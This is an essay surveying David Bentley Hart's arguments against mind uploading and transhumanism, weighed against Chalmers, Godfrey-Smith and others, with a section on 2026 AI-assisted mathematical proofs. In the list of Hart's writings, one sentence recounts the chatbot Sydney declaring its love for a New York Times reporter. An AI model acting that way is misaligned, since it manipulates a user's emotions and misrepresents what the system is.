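# David Bentley Hart's critique of transhumanism and mind uploading

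## Hart, the transhumanist hopes he rejects, and where he wrote about them

David Bentley Hart, born in Maryland in 1965, is an American philosopher, Eastern Orthodox theologian and essayist. He is a fierce critic of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to pass beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. He directs most of his scorn at its most ambitious proposal, mind uploading, which would transfer a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Hart thinks the transfer is impossible and the desire for it contemptible. A reader could accept either claim without the other. Because Hart is a theologian, readers who do not share his religion may also ask how much of his case they have any reason to accept.

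Hart grew up in an Anglican family and became Orthodox at twenty-one. His philosophy of mind is a form of idealism, the view that mind is more basic than matter. In *Mind, Soul, World*, the introduction to a colloquium he led at the University of Notre Dame, Hart (2016) called his position "theistic idealism". His funders wanted research on the place of mind within nature, and he proposed to study the place of nature within mind instead. He holds that each human soul has a limited share in God's unlimited consciousness. This idea comes partly from Neoplatonism, the late antique school in which all things flow from a single source and matter is its faintest effect. He also draws on Vedanta, the Hindu schools that interpret the Upanishads, and leans towards the one that teaches that individual selves are real but exist only within God.

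Hart blames early modern philosophy for dividing the person into a mindless machine and a bodiless ghost. He prefers the older thinkers for whom the soul was the life of the body, including appetite and sensation as much as reason. In 2005 he praised Pope John Paul II for a "complete rejection" of any dualism between flesh and spirit, in a passage that The American Conservative reproduced. From this standpoint, the people who hope to upload their minds are the ones who believe in a ghost, because they expect the mind to leave its body and continue elsewhere.

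### What transhumanists hope for

The word "transhumanism" seems to go back to the biologist Julian Huxley, according to a history of the movement by the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, and he summed up the aim as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The association is now called Humanity+, and it aims in part to "transcend our biological limitations by means of technology", according to Dartmouth Apologia's *Transhumanism and the Human Spirit*.

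Huxley's formula is mild. The futurist Mike Treder, quoted by the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender (2011), was harsher, calling it a "loathsome and cruel trick" that nature should imprison the brain inside the "weak, inefficient, fragile, and short-lived structure that is the human body". Hart's attacks fit Treder much better than they fit Huxley, and it helps to distinguish the several things that transhumanists want.

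Some transhumanists want to live longer. Bostrom finds the same wish in the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician, who doubted that people would become immortal but saw no fixed limit to how long they could live. Benjamin Franklin wished that someone could preserve him in a cask of Madeira and revive him a century later. The modern counterpart is cryonics, the storage of corpses in liquid nitrogen in the hope of reviving them later. None of these hopes requires a theory of what a mind is. A drug that slowed ageing would keep the same organism alive for longer, so Hart's arguments about computers would not apply to it.

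Others want a better body. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and six years later J. D. Bernal speculated about bionic implants. This hope is uncomfortably close to eugenics, and Bostrom acknowledges in his history that American authorities forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. He answers that transhumanists put individual liberty and everyone's welfare first. Hart is not careful about the distinction. In an undated interview, *On getting hysterical about the future*, he attributed to transhumanists a scheme for breeding a "somewhat subhuman" slave race, but he named nobody who had proposed it. The remark is a poor description of the movement that Bostrom and Pearce organized.

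Uploading goes further than either of these, since the person would leave the biological body behind altogether. Genealogies of Modernity's *The Heaven of the Transhumanists* quotes the journalist Mark O'Connell, who described the whole movement as seeking "total emancipation from biology itself". That exaggerates Condorcet's hopes but is about right for uploading. Of the three hopes, only uploading requires a particular philosophical claim about minds to be correct.

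### How an upload would work

Proponents have described three routes to mind uploading. In the most straightforward, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, image every slice and rebuild the network of cells in software. This destroys the brain, so the patient survives only if the software is the patient. A gentler version would scan a living brain in the same detail without harming it. The patient would then go on living while a computer ran the copy, which makes it hard to claim that the patient has moved into the computer.

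Gradual replacement appears to avoid both of these problems. Surgeons would swap neurons one at a time for artificial parts that do the same job, until no biological neurons remained. The philosopher David Chalmers describes this procedure in his book *Reality+* (2022), which Hart reviewed for The New Atlantis in *Reality Minus*. In Chalmers's version, the process takes weeks. After the first few cells are replaced, the patient takes a break and perhaps feels a little dazed, but otherwise behaves normally, because the simulated cells behave exactly as the old ones did. The patient will therefore say that they are conscious, and much the same happens at every later stage. By Hart's account, Chalmers considers this the safest way to move a mind, and Hart focuses his criticism on it.

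The most complete scientific results concern very small brains. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A computer model built on the diagram correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. Earlier that year a team from Harvard and Google had mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex containing about 57,000 cells, while a whole human brain has some 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram shows at best indirectly how strongly each connection acts, and it does not show how the connections change as the animal learns, which an emulation of a particular person would have to get right.

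Hart's argument does not depend on how far this work has progressed, because he holds that even a perfect emulation would have no mind. RealClearReligion's *The Mind in a Mustard Seed* (2025) discussed images of the Harvard fragment alongside his most recent book on the mind. It suggested that the materialist in the book would see them as further proof that life is the product of automatic physical processes.

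All three routes depend on the assumption that the right organization is enough for a mind, whatever the parts are made of. This assumption is usually supported by functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system and not by what the system is made of. For example, a spring with a steel bar and a bucket with a tilting lid are both mousetraps because both catch mice. Functionalists similarly define pain as the state that injury sets off and that makes a creature wince, complain and try to get away. In people, nerve cells play this role. On this view, if silicon chips played the same role, in the same relations to everything else in the system, the system would be in pain too.

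Hart concedes that functionalism is the dominant view among English-speaking philosophers of mind and in neuroscience and AI research, so he is attacking a mainstream view, not one peculiar to transhumanists. Chalmers is a complicated opponent because he is not a materialist. He takes conscious experience to be a basic feature of nature that physics leaves out, but he also holds that any system organized like a brain, in fine enough detail, would have the same experiences as that brain. Hart finds this combination very strange.

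### Where Hart wrote about it

Hart has discussed uploading in essays, reviews and interviews over two decades, many of them on other subjects, but he has not written a book about transhumanism. Most of his argument is in one essay, *Reality Minus*, a review of a book that is mainly about virtual worlds and treats uploading as one way to enter them. Several of the texts below never mention uploading but contain premises that Hart uses against it.

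- "The Anti-Theology of the Body" (2005). The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, asked Hart and Robert Jenson, a Lutheran theologian, what John Paul II's *Theology of the Body* meant for bioethics. Jenson (2005), in *Reading the Body*, drew a series of maxims out of the pope's homilies, and wondered in passing whether electronic replacements could go so far that a person would no longer know their body as their own. Hart would not play the part of adviser. The opening paragraphs, which First Things reprinted in *John Paul II vs. The Nihilists*, deny that the pope's book has any "relevance" of the kind that bioethicists look for, and the essay goes on to attack the view of the body behind projects to re-engineer the human being.

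- *The Experience of God* (2013). Hart wrote this book after a decade of popular atheist bestsellers, to explain what the major religious traditions have meant by the word "God". Its subtitle, *Being, Consciousness, Bliss*, translates a Sanskrit formula for the divine. The part on consciousness bears on uploading, because Hart argues there that mechanical analogies for the mind secretly rely on a mind to make them work. A camera, he remarks in a passage that Mars Hill Audio's *materialism and the problem of mind* quotes, does not look at pictures. He extends the point to computers.

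- "The Illusionist" (2017). The occasion was *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, by Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosophical defender of the idea that evolution built the mind out of small mechanical abilities. Hart's review, *The Illusionist*, in The New Atlantis, calls the idea that the mind is software "a fairly popular delusion". He does not discuss uploading, though the connection is plain enough, since a mind that is not software is not something one can copy to another machine.

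- "Reality Minus" (2022). Chalmers had proposed in *Reality+* that people may one day face a choice about whether to move their lives into a virtual world, much as families once decided whether to emigrate, and that the reasonable answer may often be yes. In *Reality Minus* Hart replies that nobody will ever have this choice to make, and that it would be shameful to take it. Part of the essay, on how thinkers before the modern period saw no "problem of mind" at all, also appears in his article *The absurdity of mind as machine*.

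- Two items from 2023. In May Hart published *The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all* in the magazine *Psyche*, after a chatbot that gave its name as Sydney had declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter, an episode Hart retells in the extract that Mind Matters (2023) printed. His subject there is whether a machine could become conscious, and he answers that it never can. This is a neighbouring question to uploading, and not quite the same one, since an upload would start from a human brain. Then in July came a two-hour recording, *A Conversation Between Eugene McCarraher and David Bentley Hart*. McCarraher, who teaches humanities at Villanova University, is the author of a book on capitalism as the religion of modernity. Hart's own notes put transhumanism in a list of about ten topics, somewhere between Marxism and Romanticism.

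- *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024). This is the book that Hart was planning at the 2016 colloquium, and it is his longest treatment of the mind, at just over 500 pages. He had meant to write a treatise and turned it into a dialogue in which four Greek gods argue for six days. Psyche, Eros and Hermes defend versions of the view that mind comes first. Hephaistos, the god of metalwork, speaks alone for materialism, and describes living things as "legions of exquisitely orchestrated systems within systems". Lines like that one are Hart's rendering of his opponents, so a quotation from the book needs the name of the god attached. The New Atlantis' *One to Zero*, a review, reads it as a response to the computational theory of mind at a moment when chatbots have made that theory look like common sense.

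- Interviews of 2026. In February Hart discussed the book for eighty-one minutes in *Why Materialism Can't Explain Consciousness*, which took up his idealism and the Vedantic thesis that the self is at bottom identical with infinite consciousness. Peter Wehner's interview with him for the *New York Times* followed in April. The introduction, which New Savanna's *On the character of Jesus and beauty as a category of Christian thought* (2026) reproduces, announces a conversation about Jesus and about whether suffering and evil call God's goodness into question.

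## Why Hart thinks a mind cannot be moved to a computer

Hart's case against uploading is mostly directed at one thought experiment. Chalmers uses it to defend his principle of organizational invariance, the view that a system organized like a brain would have the same experiences. Chalmers (1995) defines functional organization in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) A description of a system's organization lists its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the current states of the others and on outside input. It does not matter what the components are made of. The description must be detailed enough to determine the system's behavior, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description would probably be enough for a brain.

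### The gradual replacement argument

Chalmers begins by supposing that his principle is false, so that a silicon system could have exactly the organization of his own brain and yet feel nothing. He calls this system Robot and imagines a long series of cases between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that reach the chip into digital form, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. In the second, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and can signal to each other digitally. Chips then replace more and more neurons until none remain. Every chip does what its neuron did, so the organization and behaviour stay the same throughout.

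Chalmers has experiences and Robot has none, so experience must disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would end an entire field of experience, and a surgeon could turn the patient's consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump of that kind, and one could replace the critical neuron piece by piece until the whole change depended on a few molecules.

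Alternatively, experience might fade. Chalmers imagines a patient, Joe, about halfway along the series, at a basketball game. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, and he may complain about the noise and his throbbing head, but he actually experiences tepid pink, a distant rumble and a very mild twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but their judgement is damaged and Joe's is not. Chalmers concludes that experience most likely persists all the way to Robot. He does not call this a proof, and he admits that an opponent could accept that Joe is possible.

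The philosopher John Searle proposed a different kind of fading, in which the patient notices. Doctors hold up a red object, and the patient wants to cry out that they are going blind but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for this horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when they supported ordinary thoughts about basketball, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the panic to the chips.

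So far the argument shows at most that Robot feels something. To show that Robot's experiences match his own, Chalmers imagines a silicon backup for one small circuit in his brain and a switch that moves control between the two. If the silicon produced blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch would change how an apple looked to him, but he would not notice. He thinks this is absurd. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) disagrees, arguing that introspection might well miss a real change in experience when everything downstream of the circuit stays the same.

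Schwitzgebel accepts the set-up but disputes what follows from it. Hart does not believe that Joe could exist, so he does not discuss whether Joe could be so wrong about his own experience.

### Would the patient behave normally?

In his review for The New Atlantis, Hart complains that Chalmers's argument "presumes everything it is meant to prove". He thinks Chalmers assumes that the brain is basically a computer and that neurons are simple electrical conduits. The complaint about conduits is mistaken. Chalmers's chips have to handle chemistry as well as electricity, and he says that surgeons would replace the brain's other cells too if those cells turned out to matter. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, quotes a passage of *Reality+* that even includes blood flow. Chalmers does not assume his conclusion either, since he starts by supposing that Robot feels nothing.

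Chalmers needs to assume that a computer could calculate how each part of the brain responds to its inputs. This is a weaker assumption than that the brain is a computer, just as weather forecasters can simulate the atmosphere without assuming that it is one. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) calls it "a substantive claim" that anyone could build a duplicate brain that works this way, then assumes that it is possible in order to ask whether the duplicate would be conscious.

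Hart writes that he has never understood why Chalmers is so certain that a brain rebuilt piece by piece in circuitry would keep producing the same behaviour. He expects "progressive derangement and stupefaction" instead, and calls the procedure "a very slow process of suicide".

Searle had raised a similar possibility, that the patient might slide into paralysis, and Chalmers had called it irrelevant. Organizational invariance covers only systems that keep the original organization, so it does not apply to a patient whose chips fail to do the neurons' job. This is a good defence of the principle, but it does not support uploading, because anyone deciding whether to have the operation needs to know whether the chips would work. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organizational invariance could be true even if only systems built from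 neurons and similar cells are conscious, because the laws of nature may not allow anything else to have the right organization. A reader could therefore accept Chalmers's whole argument and still agree with Hart that nobody will ever live in a computer.

I think Hart's prediction that the patient would become deranged is more reasonable than his main reason for it. He lists features of thought, such as its unity and its being about things, which he believes no computation could reproduce. Even if he is right, the patient would not necessarily start to babble. Muscles contract when the right nerve signals arrive, so if the chips send those signals, the patient will walk and talk as before, whether or not the patient is conscious. Hart also denies that the chatbot Sydney had a mind, so he already accepts that a mindless machine can talk fluently. His prediction requires either that the chips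 fail to do everything neurons do, or that the mind influences the brain in ways that no description of the separate neurons would capture. The second idea would suit his idealism, but he does not develop it in the review.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney with no religious stake in the matter, offers a better reason to doubt that replacing neurons with chips would preserve a mind. Brains depend on timing, and a part made of different material will run slightly differently. At first the patient's behaviour changes only by a millisecond, or by a millimetre in the movement of a hand. As chips replace more neurons, the differences may grow, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to assume that experience stays the same.

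Chalmers does not appear to have answered Hart in print, and the closest he comes is his reply to Godfrey-Smith. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) argues that brains are noisy and so cannot rely on exact timing. Replacement parts therefore need only be as precise as biological noise allows. The patient's behaviour need not be identical to what it would have been, as long as it remains recognizably human and the patient does not start reporting that their experiences are fading. He suspects that such replacement is possible and that surgeons may do it in coming decades.

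This reply preserves most of the argument. Even if Joe's hand moves a millimetre further than it used to, he is still badly wrong when he calls pale pink bright red. Neither side has the evidence to settle whether the small differences would stay small through billions of replacements. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, puts the probability that conscious, roughly human-like simulated beings are possible at 10%, while Hart writes as though it were zero.

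### The living organism

Hart also makes a more general argument from biology. He observes in The New Atlantis that minds have been found only in organisms. To him, it is more sensible to think that the capacity for thought depends on the brain's enzymes, synapses and myelin, on its history of growth and regeneration, and on its ties to the rest of a particular body. Hart borrows some of this argument from Searle, whom he describes as a convinced naturalist, and none of it requires belief in God.

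The fact that all known minds belong to organisms does not prove much. Only animals flew on powered wings until engineers built aeroplanes, which did not need feathers. Chalmers adds that nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could be conscious. He thinks we should assume that both can be, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between them.

Godfrey-Smith does suggest a difference, drawing on Bruno van Swinderen's research on fly brains. Neurons send each other discrete electrical spikes, but slower rhythms also occur across large parts of the brain as ions move back and forth through cell membranes without setting off a spike. The rhythms make some spikes more likely and suppress others, and the spikes in turn alter the rhythms. A neuron that fires slightly later joins a different group of active cells. Godfrey-Smith argues that if experience depends on this interplay, a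 computer that keeps rewriting numbers in its memory would represent the rhythms without having any.

Chalmers responds that the parts of a computer do affect one another, so a good enough simulation would contain the same pattern of changes, at some level of abstraction. The two disagree about which level matters. Chalmers grants in *Mind Uploading* that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. He thinks consciousness is more like computing than wetness because of the gradual replacement argument. He now calls biological theories of consciousness "serious possibilities", though he still favours his own. That concession makes Hart's doubts about uploading respectable, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that uploading is impossible.

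Some details of Hart's version are weaker. He asks what sort of plasticity a network of chips would have. A neuron's responses change as the brain learns, and those changes are part of its function, so a chip would have to change in the same way to be a duplicate in Chalmers's sense. Hart's appeal to the brain's history of growth works better against a brain built from nothing than against gradual replacement, because a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced has already been born, grown up and learned to walk in the usual way.

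A bolder version of Hart's argument rests on the older idea of the soul, *psychē* in Greek, as the source of both life and thought. He says that wherever we find the unity of a conscious mind, we find the unity of a living thing, "perhaps to the point of identity". If life and mind are the same thing, no lifeless machine can think, however well it copies a brain. But this goes well beyond the biological evidence, and Hart mostly asserts it in the review. He would need a much fuller argument to persuade someone who thinks that life is complicated chemistry.

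### The zombie argument

Hart also suspects that Chalmers undermines his own position. Chalmers is known partly for an argument about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically just like us but without experiences. He argues that if such beings are even conceivable, conscious experience must be something beyond the brain's physical workings. Hart thinks this counts against functionalism, and it is the first reason he gives for finding Chalmers's position so odd.

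Chalmers had dealt with this in 1995 by distinguishing logical from natural possibility. Zombies are logically possible, because one can describe them without contradiction, but they are not naturally possible. In the actual world, laws connect physical systems with experience, and under those laws a system with the right organization will be conscious. A world without relativity is also logically possible, but that doesn't count against Einstein's theory. Chalmers calls his view nonreductive functionalism, because it holds that experience always accompanies the right organization but is something more than organization.

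Hart partly recognizes this. Early in the review he remarks that readers often misunderstand the zombies, and that Chalmers's own commitments seem to rule them out as physical beings. I don't think there is a contradiction here. Hart can fairly ask why nature's laws should attach consciousness to a pattern rather than to a kind of tissue. He compares Chalmers's view to sympathetic magic, like building a baseball field and expecting ghostly players to walk out of the corn. But a law that attached consciousness to neurons would be just as unexplained, and Chalmers has at least argued for his.

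Hart allows that Chalmers could drop functionalism for a theory in which any system that integrates information has experience, whatever it is made of. He says this theory still would not permit uploading, because a mind that can change platforms must be "something like code". That does not follow for gradual replacement, in which surgeons change the parts of a system that keeps running, rather than extracting a file from the patient and sending it somewhere else.

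### Copying a person and moving one

Even if all of these objections failed and the computer at the end of the process were conscious, Hart would still say that the engineers had duplicated a mind rather than transferred one. Chalmers partly agrees. A twin identical to Chalmers down to the last molecule would have the same organization and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Organizational invariance therefore cannot show that an upload is the same person as the patient.

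Chalmers gives the example of a man called Dave. Technicians scan Dave's brain without harming it and run the copy on a computer, so there are now two conscious beings. BioDave goes home to Dave's friends and possessions, while DigiDave wakes up in the computer with Dave's memories. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be exactly the same. If he was not Dave while BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave.

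One could reply that a person survives as whoever most closely continues them, so DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave is gone. But then Dave's survival depends on what happens to somebody else. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Chalmers prefers to say that Dave splits like a dividing cell and survives, in the sense that matters, as both. But he says that he is "genuinely unsure" and would hesitate to be uploaded destructively.

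The case looks different if surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon each month for a hundred months, since there are never two Daves. After the first month, he still seems clearly to be Dave, because it would be strange if replacing 1% of his brain with a working substitute had killed him. Anyone who thinks it did can imagine a smaller step, down to a single neuron. The same reasoning applies every later month, so the man with the silicon brain is also Dave. The argument is stronger if Dave stays awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness.

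One could reply that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave is dying by 1% a month without noticing. This would be the slow suicide Hart describes, but without the derangement. Chalmers answers that our brains replace their own matter over the years, so by this reasoning ordinary life would be gradually killing us too. Hart could say that a body remains one living organism when it renews itself, but not when surgeons fill it with chips. This seems to me his best answer, and it depends on his claim that a mind cannot be separated from a living body.

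The two cases are also hard to separate. If Dave survives replacement over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, and then over a few minutes. At the limit the surgeons replace everything at once, which is destructive uploading again. Chalmers accepts that the argument from the scan and the argument from gradual replacement cannot both be sound if they are extended to their limits. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that he cites, 38% leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation into new matter, and 31% towards the view that the person would die. Hart dismisses the subject in a sentence that ends in an ellipsis. He does not consider whether gradual replacement might avoid the problem, although it is the procedure he set out to attack.

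John Schwenkler, a philosopher at Florida State University, argues the point about copies more forcefully in his Commonweal review of *Reality+*. He likes the book far more than Hart does, calling it "in many respects a stunning success", but he asks why an upload would be him and not a "mental duplicate", especially since technicians could make several at once. Like Hart, he blames Descartes for the idea that a person is essentially an inner thinker who merely happens to have a body. Schwenkler says only this idea makes Chalmers's claims about survival seem reasonable. His criticism is fair to the passage he quotes, in which Chalmers simply asserts that he could upload himself to the cloud, but less fair to the argument about Dave, which relies on continuity and would work equally well for someone who thinks people are physical things.

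Hart's last objection to copying is that, if the mind were merely a pattern of electrical energy in the brain, transferring its contents would mean getting around Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. But survival does not seem to depend on the exact state of every particle, since the molecules in a living brain are always moving and changing, and nobody thinks this kills us. As Chalmers says in his reply to Godfrey-Smith, any neuron could have fired a femtosecond (a trillionth of a millisecond) later, and the person would still have behaved sensibly. A copy does not need to match the brain more closely than the brain matches itself from one moment to the next. Gradual replacement does not require a snapshot of the whole brain either, since each device can monitor one neuron until it can imitate it.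 Hart's objection would be serious if consciousness depended on delicate quantum states, but he gives no evidence that it does.

### Visiting a virtual world

Hart accepts in The New Atlantis that engineers may one day build simulated worlds of "comprehensive and immersive detail", and that people may enter them through some kind of neural port. He also agrees with Chalmers that if conscious people could live together in a simulation, their world would be as real as ours. But he denies that anyone could live there without a living body outside the simulation. Any simulated characters that visitors met there would have no minds of their own.

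Godfrey-Smith concedes less to the engineers than Hart does, and doubts that even a visitor to virtual reality would get the full experience. Headsets deal mainly with sight, and people who expect perfect virtual reality tend to assume that the other senses will follow. Godfrey-Smith's counterexamples are a hot shower, a skateboard crash and a breath of smoke from a fire, which all involve sensors spread across the whole body.

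## Why Hart thinks the mind is not a program

In *Reality Minus*, his review for The New Atlantis, Hart says that a mind could move from a brain to a computer only if it were "reducible to something like code". Gradual replacement may not need that assumption, but scanning a brain and running the result as software very nearly does. Hart's reasons for rejecting the assumption concern what computers do and what thinking is, and have little to do with biology. They therefore apply to chatbots as much as to uploads.

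### Does a computer compute anything?

Dennett calls the brain a "syntactic engine" that evolution has turned into a "semantic engine". Syntax is the set of rules for arranging symbols, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A pocket calculator, for example, follows rules about electrical signals but gives correct answers about numbers. As Hart summarises the theory, once the brain has the right syntax, the semantics of thought will follow automatically.

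Hart thinks this is backwards. People work out rules of grammar from a language they already understand, so there is no syntax without semantics, and neither exists without a mind. He then denies that a computer contains even syntax. Looking for the program inside the machine is like mistaking "the ink and paper and glue in a bound volume" for what the book says. Programmers decide which voltages stand for which symbols, and users read the symbols on a screen. Hart says the physical events in between "are not even computations". In his 2017 review of Dennett, also in The New Atlantis, he compares the computer to an abacus. One person uses it to turn meanings into physical traces and another turns the traces back into meanings, which is also how books work.

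Hart thinks the history of language confirms this. He says in the same review that no known language is primitive, and that every attempt to reconstruct a forerunner secretly relies on the grammar of a complete language. He concludes that such a forerunner is logically impossible. But early speech left no fossils, and people who already have a language will use its concepts to describe anything simpler. Biologists likewise use fully developed eyes to study how the first light-sensitive cells worked, even though those cells came first.

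None of this depends on religion. Searle, a naturalist whom Hart admires, argued in 1980 that following rules for symbols is not enough to understand them. He later added that nothing is a symbol until somebody treats it as one. With enough ingenuity, he said, someone could interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. If so, we would learn nothing about the brain by calling it a computer.

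Chalmers answered that a system runs a program only if its parts cause one another to change as the program specifies and are also set up to respond correctly to inputs they never actually receive. If a typist had pressed a different key, a laptop would have produced a different letter, no matter who was watching. A wall would not have, even if its molecules pass through a series of states that someone could label as the typing of a letter. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also treats computation as an objective feature of certain mechanisms. He holds that a computing mechanism has the function of transforming its inputs according to a rule, and that the inputs do not need to mean anything.

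This seems right, and it shows a weakness in the comparison with a book. If everyone vanished tonight and a falling branch hit a lift's call button, the lift would still come to the correct floor. In a novel, by contrast, the sentence on page 40 does not cause the sentence on page 41, and nothing happens until someone reads it.

Hart is still right that some of what we say about computers depends on interpretation. If a circuit gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, it computes "and" when high stands for "true", but "or" when low stands for "true". The engineer chooses what the voltages represent, but that choice does not change what they do. Chalmers's principle depends only on what they do, because he defines functional organization in terms of parts, states and causes, without mentioning symbols. Hart's objection is therefore stronger against Dennett's slogan than against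 Chalmers's principle.

How a physical event comes to be about something else remains a real problem. A lift's controller has no idea what a floor is, and philosophers have not agreed on what would give its signals meaning. Some appeal to an event's causes and others to the function evolution gave it. But the problem is just as hard for neurons. A nerve cell's firing has no more intrinsic meaning than a voltage does, and Hart himself says that brains are no more semantic engines than computers are. He concludes that mind must come before physical events. Even if that is true, it gives no reason to prefer neurons to chips. If a mind can think by means of neurons, Hart needs a further reason why it could not think by means of chips. He offers one when he claims that mind and life are inseparable, but the argument about syntax does not support that claim.

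### The desire for truth

Hart also thinks that a computer lacks the motive that makes thought possible. To search for something, a person must have some idea of what would count as finding it. "We want to know because we already know more than we understand", he writes in The New Atlantis. No single answer satisfies this desire, because the mind ultimately wants truth as such. Hart believes that even recognising an object or judging a statement depends on this desire. In *All Things Are Full of Gods*, the character Eros says that no machine "ventures out from itself in desire" towards the whole of reality, in a passage that Worrell-Welch quotes in *A Philosophy to Generate and Sustain Better Societies*.

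Hart uses this desire here to explain human originality, and later to condemn life in a simulation. He argues that because people want more than any particular answer, they can revise their most basic concepts and make discoveries that no existing procedure had prepared them for. He says no algorithm could simulate this openness. In the review he names Nicholas of Cusa, Śaṅkara and Maurice Blondel as thinkers who argued for such a desire, but he does not present their arguments and says he will "simply assert" the conclusion.

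Hart's step from desire to a limit on algorithms is doubtful. Fixed rules can produce results that even the people who wrote them did not foresee. Hart offers no theorem to support the step, whereas the physicist Roger Penrose tried to derive a limit on computers from Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove. Many philosophers reply to Penrose that the theorem would limit human minds in the same way, as the theologian Mark Edwards notes in *The Fathers, Computers and Us* (2025).

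The mathematics of 2026 provides a direct test. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use addition and multiplication to turn several numbers into new ones. For some of these maps, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, which guarantees that the map is reversible within a small region around any point. According to the conjecture, such a map is also reversible everywhere, so no two points land in the same place.

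In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm where the three points land.

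Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Making the determinant constant seems to require satisfying 1,329 equations at once, while a typical polynomial of the right size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

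Mathematicians later worked out why the counterexample exists. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted to a well-chosen three-dimensional family. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why the restriction works.

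In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of as an ordinary paper. The proof is 17 million lines long. The next day, after several independent programs had checked it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Alpöge also worked on the proof, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026).

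Nobody had the Jacobian map before Claude found it, so Hart is wrong if he means that no algorithm could make an important and unexpected discovery. He might mean more narrowly that no algorithm could change the basic concepts of a subject. The Jacobian map doesn't change any basic concepts, since it consists of ordinary polynomials. The Riemann proof might, but the Lean and Mathlib communities say that mathematicians have yet to explain its new ideas.

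Hart could reply, as he wrote in 2022, that any flexibility an algorithm has is a product of "the human desire for truth". People did build Claude, write the mathematics it learned from and want to know whether the conjectures were true. But this explains where the ability came from, not what its limits are. Students also learn from other people's work and solve problems that their teachers set.

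The reply is weaker still against uploading, because an upload would start from a person who already wanted to know things. If that desire depends on how the brain is organized, a good enough copy would have it too. Hart has to deny this dependence, and no theorem from Claude could settle whether he is right.

These results also don't show whether Claude understood what it was doing or experienced anything while doing it. The programs that checked the Riemann proof show that something can be very reliable without understanding. Two of them are mathematically guaranteed never to accept a false proof, yet nobody supposes that they care about truth. People can be in a similar position. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

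Piccinini and Matteo Colombo have written that progress in AI "lends plausibility" to the theory that minds are computing systems. It does so mainly by removing an objection. Claude's success does not show that Alpöge's brain runs a program, because two very different processes can reach the same theorem. Edwards suggests that if a computer gives every outward sign of thinking, either it has an inner life or thinking does not require one. Hart cannot easily accept the second possibility, because he makes conscious desire the basis of thought. That possibility would also be bad news for someone considering an upload, since a person would not survive as a copy that went on proving theorems but felt nothing.

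### Is *Anna Karenina* random?

In Hart's *All Things Are Full of Gods*, the character Hermes argues from the theory of data compression, in a passage that Charles Carman quotes at length in his review for The New Atlantis. If a sequence of twenty numbers repeats a thousand times, a computer can store it once with an instruction to repeat it, but it can't shorten a random sequence of the same total length this way. Hermes claims that meaningful writing resembles the random sequence. He says that *Anna Karenina*, as a string of letters, is "utterly random" and that no conceivable algorithm could reproduce it, yet its meaning becomes more definite as the novel goes on. He concludes that meaning and predictability are inversely related, which would put meaning beyond any machine that works by finding patterns.

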